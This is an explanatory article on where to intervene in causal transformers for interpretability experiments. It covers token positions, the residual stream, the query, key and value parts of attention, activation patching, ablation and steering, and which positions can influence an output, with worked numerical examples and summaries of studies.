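# Where to intervene in a causal transformer: token positions, queries, keys and values in interpretability experiments

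## Transformers, token positions and activation patching

Language models predict the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. Almost all leading ones are causal transformers, neural networks in which the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what such a network computes to make a prediction. In their standard experiment, called an intervention, they overwrite part of the model's internal state midway through a run, let the run finish and look at the new prediction.

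The network keeps a separate state for every token, so an intervention has a token position as well as a layer. It is easy to choose the wrong position, because information in a causal transformer moves between tokens only from earlier ones to later ones. A change made too late in the text can leave the prediction the same even though the model relied on the information the researchers meant to change.

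### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the left. For example, the text "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna" pairs people with cities and then repeats the first person's name, with dots standing for filler. A model that picks up the pattern should predict "Oslo" as the next token. With no filler and one token per word, the first "Anna" is at position 1, "Oslo" at 2, "Ben" at 3, "Rome" at 4 and the second "Anna" at 5.

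The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running state that the model keeps for that position through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around this running state, which they call the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first through its attention block and then through its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network):

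$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell},\dots,x_i^{\ell}), \qquad x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$. Models also rescale the state before passing it to each block, though interpretability papers often leave this step out of the formulas. The MLP applies the same weights at every position and processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions.

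After the last layer, the model converts the state at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The state at position 2 is thus used to predict the token at position 3. In the example, the prediction "Oslo" comes from the state at position 5, so position 5 is the readout position. By the last layer, that state holds much more than the word "Anna". Elhage and colleagues avoid the older term "embedding" partly because some of the space in a position's state is often used for information about other tokens.

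### One attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side and add up their outputs. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, used eight per layer. From the state at each position a head computes a query (what the position looks for), a key (what other positions can find it by) and a value (what it passes on when another position reads it):

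$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

Call $i$ the reader position and $j$ the source position. The head scores every pair:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

The second case is the causal mask. The $d$ in the first is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues explain the square root with a short calculation: if the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$, so long vectors would produce huge scores and push the softmax towards all or nothing. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1. The softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

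$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Any position after the query position gets an attention weight of exactly zero, however well its key matches the query. The matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of value vectors back into the residual stream's space.

Suppose that at position 5 the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 0, 3, 0, 1 and 0 (invented numbers). The weights are then about 0.04, 0.78, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.04, so position 5 receives mostly the value from "Oslo" and a little of the value from "Rome". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory searched by content, in which the weights pick out the matching addresses and the output is an average of what they contain. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts of this mechanism are separate. Queries and keys determine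 which positions a head reads from, while values and $W_O$ determine what information it takes from them, so changing a query, a key or a value tests a different part of the mechanism.

To represent word order, older models add a position vector to each token's starting state. Modern ones typically apply the position to the query and key inside each head, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

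### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt, computing the states of many positions in parallel. In decoding, it generates tokens one at a time, appending each token and computing the states of its position before picking the next.

The causal mask lets the model decode new tokens without recomputing old positions. Later tokens cannot change the state at an earlier position, so its keys and values stay valid, and the model stores them at every layer in the KV cache. In the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the cache at position $t$ holds $k_s = W_K h_s$ and $v_s = W_V h_s$ for every $s \le t$, where $h_s$ is the state at position $s$ in the layer concerned. Each new token adds one key and one value per head, and its query attends to all of these entries, while old queries are not used again.

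The cache takes up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which needs about 320 KiB per token and 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. For interpretability, the timing matters more than the size, because each entry records the state as it was when the model processed that token. If a researcher later edits the state at an old position without updating the cache, the edit won't affect later tokens.

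### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another and measuring how much the output shifts toward that of the first run. The technique developed between 2020 and 2022, in work by Vig and colleagues on gender bias and by Meng and colleagues on where GPT models store facts. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

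The experiment needs two prompts of equal length that differ in one detail, such as "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna" and "Anna Lima … Ben Rome … Anna".

1. Run the model on the Oslo prompt and save its internal states. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the Lima prompt and record the logits. This is the recipient run, still unmodified, and its top prediction should be "Lima".
3. Run the Lima prompt again. At the chosen layer and position, overwrite the state with the donor's state from the same layer and position, then let the model carry on.
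4. Compare the logits for "Oslo" and "Lima" with those from the first two runs.

The end of step 3 is especially important. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run as one that computes all states in their normal order, inserts the new value when it reaches the patched location, and continues from there. The change therefore spreads through the later layers at the same position, and to positions further right wherever an attention head reads the patched position.

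The patched state can be the whole residual stream at one position, or something smaller, such as the output of one head or one neuron. For example, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches single heads just before the multiplication by $W_O$. It also uses the word "donor". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) instead call the two runs source and destination, and warn readers that these terms are unrelated to sources and destinations in attention.

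To measure the result, researchers mostly use the logit difference, here $LD = \text{logit(Oslo)} - \text{logit(Lima)}$. Recovery expresses the patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the donor run has a logit difference of +4, the recipient run −4 and the patched run +2, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise their results this way and recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

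They also point out a weakness in this measure. The logit difference rises whether the right answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's decreases. If a patch merely disrupts the recipient run so that it favours neither city, the logit difference is 0. With the numbers above, that counts as a recovery of 0.5, although the patch brought in no information about Oslo. It helps to check the two logits separately before drawing conclusions from an intermediate score.

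The choice of prompts also affects what a patch can find. Comparing Oslo with Lima traces the identity of the city, while changing the last name to "Ben" would trace which person the text has come back to. Neither comparison can reveal anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a city should come next. The method of corrupting the recipient prompt matters too. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the key words. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with noise and then with swapped words, the peak effect in the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur with ordinary text, which would be a good reason to prefer swapped words.

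Even with a good pair, some recovery can come from a patch's side effects. To guard against this, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* requires the real patch to outperform two controls. The first takes the donor's states from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any recovery that remains cannot depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of random heads at the same positions.

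### Ablation and steering

Ablation needs no donor, because researchers overwrite a state with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) and see what stops working. Ablation is less selective than patching. A state at "Oslo" may encode that the word is a city, that it is in English and that it followed "Anna", and zeroing the state deletes all of that.

Setting a neuron to zero does not reliably remove its signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows this with a common scale for interventions on a single neuron. The scale assigns +1 to the neuron's value on the original prompt, −1 to its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 to the midpoint. If these values are 3 and 1, patching in the partner's value moves the neuron to −1 on the scale, which completely reverses the signal. Setting the neuron to zero moves it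 to −2, well past a complete reversal. If the values were 3 and −3, zero would be the midpoint, and setting the neuron to zero would remove the signal. Zeroing can therefore have quite different effects on different neurons, and the experimenter has to check the values to know which effect it has.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and keeps what was there:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha u$$

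Researchers usually build the direction $u$ from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does for positive and negative sentiment. If $u$ is the donor's state minus the recipient's state at the place being steered, and the strength $\alpha$ is 1, adding $\alpha u$ to the recipient's state gives the donor's state, so steering is the same as patching. In practice, researchers tend to average $u$ over many prompts and choose whatever $\alpha$ produces a visible change. A successful steer therefore shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the model was using that direction at that position to produce its ordinary answer.

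### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The patch from Oslo into Lima is meant to restore an answer in a run that lacks it, which researchers call denoising. In noising, they patch from a run without the behaviour into a run that has it and see whether the behaviour breaks. On the usual reading, as summarised in the library *reward-lens* (2026), noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

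Restoring states in a spoiled run and breaking them in a good run can give different results for the same circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose the model finds "Oslo" only if the state at position 2 carries a mark for "comes after Anna" and the state at position 5 carries "Anna". A spoiled prompt such as "Clara Oslo … Ben Rome … David" provides neither. Restoring one state alone doesn't bring back the answer, because the other is still missing, so a researcher who only restores would conclude that neither matters. Breaking either state in the good run destroys the answer, so breaking finds both. If the model instead has two redundant routes to the answer, restoring either route is enough to recover it, so restoring finds both routes, while breaking one at a time finds neither.

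Restoring activations can also hide the importance of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". The head's output is just as necessary, but the neuron's saved value already reflects it. Patching later states therefore seems especially effective because those states include the results of earlier computation.

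### Total and direct effect

In an ordinary patch the model recomputes everything downstream, so the measured change is the total effect. It includes every route from the patched state to the output. The direct effect is the change along one route while the other routes keep their old values. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a one-layer transformer, whose logits at the last position $n$ are

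$$\text{Attn}\,W_U + \text{MLP}(\text{Attn} + x_n)\,W_U + x_n W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns states into logits. The attention output appears twice. Replacing it in the first term only gives its direct effect on the logits, and replacing it inside the MLP only gives the indirect effect. Researchers call such selective replacement path patching. Since the formula contains only the state at the last position, a head's output anywhere else has no direct effect on these logits at all. Whatever it contributes has to travel through attention in a later layer.

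Total and direct effects can differ a lot, because later components may offset a change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 0.7 of what an ablated component had contributed, leaving a total effect of 0.3. Many researchers have described this as self-repair, as though the backups switched on in response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that description. Using true-or-false statements in four models, they gradually weakened the signal of one or two decisive neurons and tracked 81 downstream units. They found that 68 units responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. They argue that this opposition is already present in the intact model and that ablation releases it. If so, a small total effect correctly measures how much the behaviour depends on a component, but it can badly understate how much that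 component writes.

### Where does the model find "Oslo"?

In the running example, the readout position is 5 and the answer is at position 2. A single attention layer can't use the pattern to connect them. A head at position 5 can attend to "Anna", but the starting state of "Oslo" doesn't record that "Anna" came before it. Elhage and colleagues found that small attention-only models solve this kind of task with heads they call induction heads, which develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

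The two layers could produce "Oslo" in more than one way. A first-layer head at position 2 might write "comes after Anna" into the state at "Oslo", and a second-layer head at position 5 might then search for that mark and copy the city. Alternatively, a first-layer head at position 5 might find the earlier "Anna" and record its position, and a second-layer head might then read the token immediately after it. Both mechanisms predict "Oslo", so a test that checks only the answer can't distinguish them. In both, patching the state at position 1 after the first layer is too late, because a first-layer head has already read "Anna". A patch at position 2 might remove the mark, the city or both, and a patch at position 5 might replace the search or insert the finished answer. The experimenter therefore has to work out at which positions a change would test how the model finds "Oslo".

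## Which positions can influence a given output

An experimenter can rule out many positions before running the model, because a change there cannot reach the output. A patch at such a position gives a null result by construction, because the model's wiring or the choice of prompts guarantees it whatever mechanism the model uses.

### The reachability rule

The state that leaves layer $l$ at position $p$ is written $x_p^{l+1}$ because it is also the state that enters the next layer. The next layer adds its outputs to this state at position $p$. The state can affect other positions only through attention, and the causal mask prevents positions to the left of $p$ from attending to it. Changing the state can therefore alter the next layer's output only at $p$ and at positions to its right.

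The layer after that receives changed states only at $p$ and later positions, so the same argument applies at every layer up to the last. The state after layer $l$ at position $p$ can therefore affect the state at position $p'$ in a later layer only if $p' \ge p$.

If token positions run from left to right on a grid and layers from bottom to top, influence travels only straight up or up and to the right. A state therefore cannot affect earlier positions or other states at the same depth. With ordinary attention, a single layer can carry information any distance to the right, because the softmax gives every permitted position a weight above zero, though that weight may be tiny.

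Within a layer, the query at position $i$ affects only the attention output at position $i$, while the key and value at $i$ can affect the outputs at $i and every later position. In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues derive gradients, which measure how much a small change in a vector would change the training loss, for a simplified attention without softmax. These gradients have the same pattern. The gradient for a query contains a term from its own position only, while the gradient for a key or value sums terms from its own position to the end of the sequence.

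### A grid of four positions and two layers

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, the model has two layers and the readout is at position 4. The table lists, from the top of the model down, where a change can alter the output.

| Changed part | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after layer 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| MLP output in layer 2 | no | no | no | yes |
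| Query in layer 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Key or value in layer 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State after layer 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MLP output in layer 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Query in layer 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Key or value in layer 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

After layer 2, the model only turns states into logits, separately at each position, so the states at positions 1 to 3 can no longer affect the output at any later position. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) notes that, in a model of any depth, an edit to the prompt's states after the last layer can act only through the final prompt token.

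In layer 2, position 4 still attends to positions 1 to 3, so the keys and values at those positions can affect its output. The layer 2 queries at positions 1 to 3 have no effect on that output, because each query only changes the state at its own position, and no later layer reads that state. The layer 2 MLPs at those positions have no effect for the same reason.

In layer 1, queries at earlier positions can also affect the output at position 4. The query at position 2 helps determine the state at position 2, from which layer 2 computes the key and value that position 4 reads. In the Oslo example, a first-layer head might use the query at position 2 to find "Anna" and mark "Oslo" as coming after it. Position 1 is an exception because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so its query has no effect in any layer.

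A deeper model has the same pattern. At positions before the output position, MLPs and queries are inert only in the last layer, except for the first position's queries, which are inert in every layer. In a 32-layer model, the MLP in layer 31 at an early position can still change the output, because it affects that position's keys and values in layer 32.

Engineers use this asymmetry to speed up prefill. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) runs the lower layers normally, but in the upper layers it computes only the keys and values for most prompt tokens and skips the rest of the layer, including the MLP. In the last layer, skipping this work would not change the output. In the upper layers below it, the skipped work would have fed into the next layer's keys and values, so *RidgeFill* uses a fitted linear map to predict each upper layer's input from a lower layer's state. On long prompts,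 Qwen3.8-27B produced its first output token 1.25 to 1.31 times faster with this method, and its score on RULER, a test of long-context tasks, fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points at the two lengths tested.

### Two prompts that begin alike

The prompts also limit where a donor patch can have an effect. The reachability rule implies that the state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. If the donor and recipient prompts agree on every token before position $d$, their states before $d$ are identical at every layer. A donor patch there replaces a vector with a copy of itself, so recovery is zero.

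With the readout at position $r$, informative donor patches therefore lie in the interval

$$d \le p \le r$$

For "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna" and "Anna Lima … Ben Rome … Anna", again with no filler, $d$ is 2 and $r$ is 5. A patch at position 1 has no effect at any layer. This doesn't show that the model ignores position 1, since both of the mechanisms sketched earlier for finding "Oslo" depend on the first "Anna". Testing that position with a donor patch requires prompts that differ there, such as one that starts with "Clara Oslo".

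Some patches inside the interval also have no effect. Before the first layer, a state depends only on its own token and position, so patching "Ben" at position 3 changes nothing, even though 3 is greater than $d$. After layer 1, the state at "Ben" may contain information about "Oslo" or "Lima", so the same patch can have an effect. After the last layer, only a patch at $p = r$ can have an effect.

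Ablation and steering can also act before $d$, because neither copies a state from a partner prompt. Setting the state at position 1 to zero changes it even if every prompt begins with "Anna". The upper limit $p \le r$ still holds. Ablation is, again, a less selective test than patching.

An intervention that is guaranteed to have no effect is useful for checking code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative instructions backfire, includes a check that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly. Patching just before $d$ is a stricter test because it runs the whole patching procedure and should still leave the recipient's logits unchanged, up to rounding. If the logits change, the code is probably writing to the wrong position.

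### The state that chooses a token sits one position earlier

Researchers can easily place $r$ one position too far to the right. The model uses the state at position $t-1$ to choose token $t$, and computes the state at position $t$ only after that choice. In the running example, a researcher studying how the model chose "Oslo" (token 6) cannot change that choice by patching the state at position 6. The patch may well change token 7 and everything after it, though, which can make the intervention look as if it worked.

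The state at position 6 contains "Oslo" because that token is now the input there. This would be true even if the researcher had typed the word in by hand, so finding "Oslo" at position 6 does not show how the model produced it.

This problem is worst when researchers run the model once on a prompt together with its correct answer and record all the states, which is called teacher forcing. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* explains that the state at the final prompt token then predicts the first answer token, and the state at each answer token predicts the next one. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has three, the predictions are read out at positions 20, 21 and 22. Each readout position is the last position that can influence its prediction. An edit to the prompt's states after the last layer can change only the prediction of the first answer token.

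*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies a model's choices between options with different rewards and time horizons. It correctly places its residual-stream patches at the last token before the model's choice.

### Sliding windows

Some models restrict attention to a window of the $W$ most recent positions, including the current one. Position $i$ then reads only from positions $i-W+1$ to $i$, so one layer can carry information at most $W-1$ positions to the right. A state that has already left layer $l$ has $L-l$ layers ahead of it in a model of $L$ layers. If the readout is at the last position, $n$, the state at $p$ can reach it only if

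$$n - p \le (L - l)(W - 1)$$

With two layers, a window of 3 and the readout at position 7, a change to the starting states can affect the readout only from position 3 onwards. A change after layer 1 can affect it only from position 5, and a change after layer 2 only at position 7. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, show that a change to the starting states can be at most $L(W-1)$ positions before the readout and still affect it. They note that the common figure of about $LW$ comes from counting positions instead of steps. *LT2* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times in a loop, proves by induction that the reachable positions are exactly those within the limit.

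Several current models mix windowed layers with full-attention layers. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window followed by one full-attention layer. A full-attention layer anywhere above the patched state removes the limit on distance, because the readout position can attend directly to the patched position in that layer.

Within a sliding-window layer, a position can still attend only to positions inside the window. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-4, a vision-language model, which converts an image into vectors that take up positions in the sequence as words do. At the model's released setting, an image takes up about 1,080 positions, so any text before the image is more than one window away from a question after it. The question tokens cannot attend to that text in the sliding-window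 layers, and blocking that attention there would have no effect by construction. When the image takes up only 261 positions, the whole prompt fits into the window and the question's attention spreads to the earlier text.

The formula gives an upper limit, and models can fall far short of it. DeLise and Cromelin ran five models with a cache that kept only the latest 512 positions. Each prompt contained a secret code, followed by filler and a question about the code. They compared each model's scores for four candidate answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the code had just moved out of direct reach, accuracy was 100% for Muse Glimmer, 97% for Mistral 7B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B and 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

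Two layers are enough to cover that distance, so limited reach doesn't explain why the Qwen models did so badly. The two best models both have sliding windows in their published designs, which may have taught them to pass information along, but the five models differ in many other ways. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also notes that the effective reach of stacked windows grows much more slowly than $LW$ and favours recent tokens.

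### An experiment on left and right

The interval $d \le p \le r$ explains a zero result in *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026). The paper studies how models answer questions such as "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" about a scene with three coloured shapes in a row or column. Three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral) received the scene as an image or as a written description. Their underlying language models received only the description. The scene always came before the question.

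Song and colleagues made two kinds of prompt pair, in which the two prompts have opposite correct answers. In a location swap, the two objects trade places in the scene and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the objects trade places in the question and the scene stays the same. They kept only the pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on both prompts, because some models do poorly on such pairs even when their accuracy looks respectable. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5, for example, scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both prompts of a pair right.

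They then copied whole residual-stream states from the donor run into the recipient run, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. The groups included the source tokens (which describe or depict the scene), the two object names in the question, and the last token before the answer. Their main measure was the share of pairs in which patching changed the preferred answer to the donor's.

Under a location swap, the most effective token position to patch came later in the prompt at deeper layers. Patching worked best at the source tokens in the early to middle layers, at the object names in the question in the middle layers, and at the last token in the late layers. With a written scene, patching the object names in the description restored the donor's answer in up to about 95% of pairs for the vision-language models and 73% for the language models alone. With an image, patching all the image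 tokens restored nearly every answer. Patching only the tokens inside the two objects' outlines was less effective than patching the full rows or columns through them, which suggests that location information extends beyond the objects themselves.

We would expect this sequence if the question's object names receive the locations from the scene and the last token then receives the result. But the late success at the last token is weak evidence for this account, because almost any mechanism would produce it.

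Under role reversal, patching the source tokens restored almost nothing at any layer. Patching the object names in the question worked well, and so did patching the last token in late layers. Song and colleagues explain that the source tokens come before the question, so their states are identical in the two runs. Here $d$ is the position of the first object name in the question, so every source token lies to its left. Patching the source tokens would have restored just as little in a model that relied entirely on the scene. The location swap shows that these models do rely on the scene, because patching the same tokens in that experiment could reverse the answer.

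Because the question comes after the scene, no state at a scene token can depend on which object the question is about. If the question came first, $d$ would fall before the scene, and role-reversal patches at the source tokens could have an effect. An experimenter who wants to know whether the question affects how a model encodes the scene would have to put the question first.

To test whether the locations pass from the scene to the question, Song and colleagues patched in the opposite direction. They put source states from the swapped run into the original run and examined the states at the question's object names in later layers. To detect location in a state, they computed a location ID for each place by subtracting the average for each type of object from the objects' states, then averaging over all objects in that place.

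The patches shifted the later states towards the swapped layout. They flipped 51% to 69% of answers when applied to all image tokens, and 10% to 24% when applied to the objects in a written description. These figures are averages over all layers, including late ones where a source patch can have little effect, so the effect at the best layer must be larger.

They also steered the object names in the question directly, by adding the difference between two location IDs. In the most responsive layer, this flipped 75% to 94% of answers with an image and 46% to 87% with a description, far more than random directions of the same length. Together with the source patches, this is good evidence that information passes from the scene to the question and then to the answer.

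The model can represent each object's role only from the question onwards, so Song and colleagues looked for it at the object names in the question. They took the difference between an object's state when the question was about its location and its state when it served as the reference point. This difference pointed in a similar direction for different objects. Steering along that direction improved the models' consistency under role reversal on What'sUp, a benchmark based on photographs, by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and input.

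### What can affect the output and what does

Inside the interval, only an experiment can show whether a state matters, so zero effect there is a finding about the model. For example, Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit additions in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Yan copied states from one sum into another, either at the last token only or at all the other tokens, and checked whether the model gave the first sum's answer. Up to layer 16, patching all the other tokens transferred the answer about 99% of the time, and patching the last token never did. From layer 17, patching the last token always transferred it, and patching the others almost never did.

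After layer 17, the earlier positions still have 15 attention layers through which they could reach the output, but the model makes no use of them for this task. Yan confirmed this by setting attention outputs to zero. Doing so in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more, and including layer 17 brought it down to about zero. (Yan's text puts the point at which attention becomes dispensable one layer earlier, but the figures from both experiments agree on layer 17 as the last one that matters.)

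Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. They skipped one layer at a time for all tokens up to a random point and measured what changed after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly affected later tokens, except for some layers at the top. The same layers did affect predictions at the positions where they ran, so they seem to work mainly on predicting the next token. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same tendency in models trained on protein sequences.

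Engineers would like to predict from attention weights which tokens matter. *UniPrefill* (2026) speeds up prefill by dropping tokens that receive almost no attention from the last few positions. However, a low attention weight is weaker evidence about mechanism than a patching result, because a token that receives almost no attention from the last position may still have influenced it through a token in between.

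Late layers can still matter at earlier positions, despite the findings of Csordás and colleagues. One baseline in *RidgeFill* roughly leaves these layers out for most of the prompt by feeding every upper layer the same unchanged state from a lower layer. On Qwen3-8B, this baseline scored 49.6 points lower than the fitted map at retrieving facts planted in that part of the prompt. Even with the map, Johnston and Smith found in early tests that the model returned the right number except for its last digit. The average loss over all tokens hid such errors, which fell mostly on strings that the model has to copy exactly, such as numbers, identifiers and names. How much the upper layers matter at earlier positions thus depends on the task, and an experiment on word problems can miss an effect that a copying task would reveal.

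## What changing a query, a key or a value tests

The interval $d \le p \le r$ gives the positions where a change can matter, but not which part of the state to change there. Patching the whole residual stream at one position alters its queries, keys and values in every layer above. If the output changes, the patched position may be attending to different positions, later positions may be attending to it more or less, or they may be receiving different information from it. Patching the queries, keys and values separately can distinguish these cases.

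### One attention read with two sources

This example uses one head with one reader position and two source positions, and omits the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The reader's query is (1,0). The sources have keys (2,0) and (0,2), and their values are the single numbers 10 and 0. The scores are 2 and 0, the softmax gives the first source a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, and the output is 8.81. The table shows the effect of changing one vector at a time.

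| Change | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 8.81 |
| Query becomes (0,1) | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 1.19 |
| First key becomes (0,2) | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Second value becomes 10 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 10.0 |

The query belongs to the reader position, and changing it tests how the reader selects its sources. Here the donor's query matches the second key, so the reader now takes most of its input from the second source. The key and value both belong to the source position. Changing the key tests what makes a reader attend to that source, while changing the value tests what information the source passes on once a reader attends to it.

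Only the value change leaves the attention weights unchanged. Its effect is the weight times the change in the value, here 0.12 × 10, or about 1.19. A value patch at a source that the reader hardly attends to therefore has little effect, even if the value contains the information the researcher is looking for.

Changing one source's key, by contrast, shifts the weight on every source, because the weights must add up to 1. The second source's weight rose from 0.12 to 0.50 even though its key and score stayed the same. With more sources, the weights on all the unchanged ones would grow or shrink by the same factor. So when attention to a source rises, the cause may be entirely a change at a different source.

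You can't tell from the output alone which vector changed. Lowering the first value from 10 to 5.68 gives an output of 5.0, just as changing the first key did. Patching a head's whole output has the same ambiguity because it replaces the combined effect of the attention weights and the values.

### How many readers a change affects

A query affects only the read at its own position, while a key or value affects the reads at its own position and every later one. In a prompt of 600 tokens, changing the key at position 2 affects the reads at 599 positions in that layer alone, and each of those positions can pass the effect on in the layers above. The answer may therefore change because some position in between read the new key, not because of the read the experimenter meant to test.

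To test a single read, researchers recompute attention at one reading position with the donor's keys or values and keep the original ones for all other reading positions. No ordinary run could produce this combination, because each source position has only one key and one value per head. Like path patching, this method isolates one route through the model.

### When the query and the key both differ

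Write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$ for the differences between the donor's vectors and the recipient's. If both change, the score changes by

$$(q+\Delta q)\cdot(k+\Delta k) - q\cdot k = \Delta q\cdot k + q\cdot\Delta k + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k$$

Patching the query alone produces only the first term, and patching the key alone produces only the second. The third term appears only when both vectors change, and it sometimes accounts for the whole effect.

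Suppose the recipient's query is (1,0) and both of its keys are (0,0), while the donor's query is (0,1) and its first key is (0,2). The values are 10 and 0 in both runs. Changing only the query or only the key adds zero to the first key's score, but the interaction between the two changes adds 2. The recipient's output therefore stays at 5.0 if we patch either one alone, and rises to the donor's 8.81 if we patch both. Testing them one at a time would show zero recovery in both cases, as in the earlier logic-gate example with two necessary states.

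The opposite mistake is also possible, because patching only the query or only the key can have a large effect even when the two runs attend in the same way. Suppose the recipient has the query (1,0) and first key (2,0), and the donor has the query (0,1) and first key (0,2). The score is 2 in both runs, but the three terms are −2, −2 and +4, so patching either one alone lowers the score to 0. Something like this can happen when the prompts contain the same pattern with different names, such as "Anna" twice in one and "Clara" twice in the other.

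Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to patch both sides in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. They gave the model lists of 29 numbers in which the sequence of steps between neighbours eventually repeats. One list ends in 444, 450, a step of +6. Earlier in the list, a step of +6 was followed by a step of −8, from 417 to 409, so the next number should be 450 − 8, or 442. The paper counts the start marker as position 0, which puts 409 at position 27 and 450 at position 57. The model predicts the next number from the comma at position 58.

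Simple linear regressions could recover the step of −8 from the state at position 27 after about the seventh layer. To test whether the model uses it, Chowdhury and colleagues pasted states from this run into a run on a list in which every number was 100. If the model retrieves the step and adds it to the last number, the patch should shift its prediction towards 92. They patched one position at a time, from a chosen layer up to the last. They also replaced the query at the final comma, from the next layer upwards. They considered this necessary because a list of identical numbers has no pattern to continue, so the final comma's own query wouldn't direct attention to position 27. Patching the source state alone would change the attention score only by $q\cdot\Delta k$, where $q$ is that unpatched query.

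With both changes in place, the probability of the expected answer rose clearly when they patched position 27, from about layer 14 onwards. This is good evidence that the state at position 27 carries the step and that the model can add it to a new number. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds position 27, because the query came from the donor. The measure also counted only the answer with the right step, and each list has that step at one place in the first cycle. If the final comma had read another patched position just as successfully, it would have picked up a different step, and the score would have stayed low. Patching the state also changes the key and the value together, so the result doesn't show which of them the recipient run lacked.

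### Separate patches in a vision-language model

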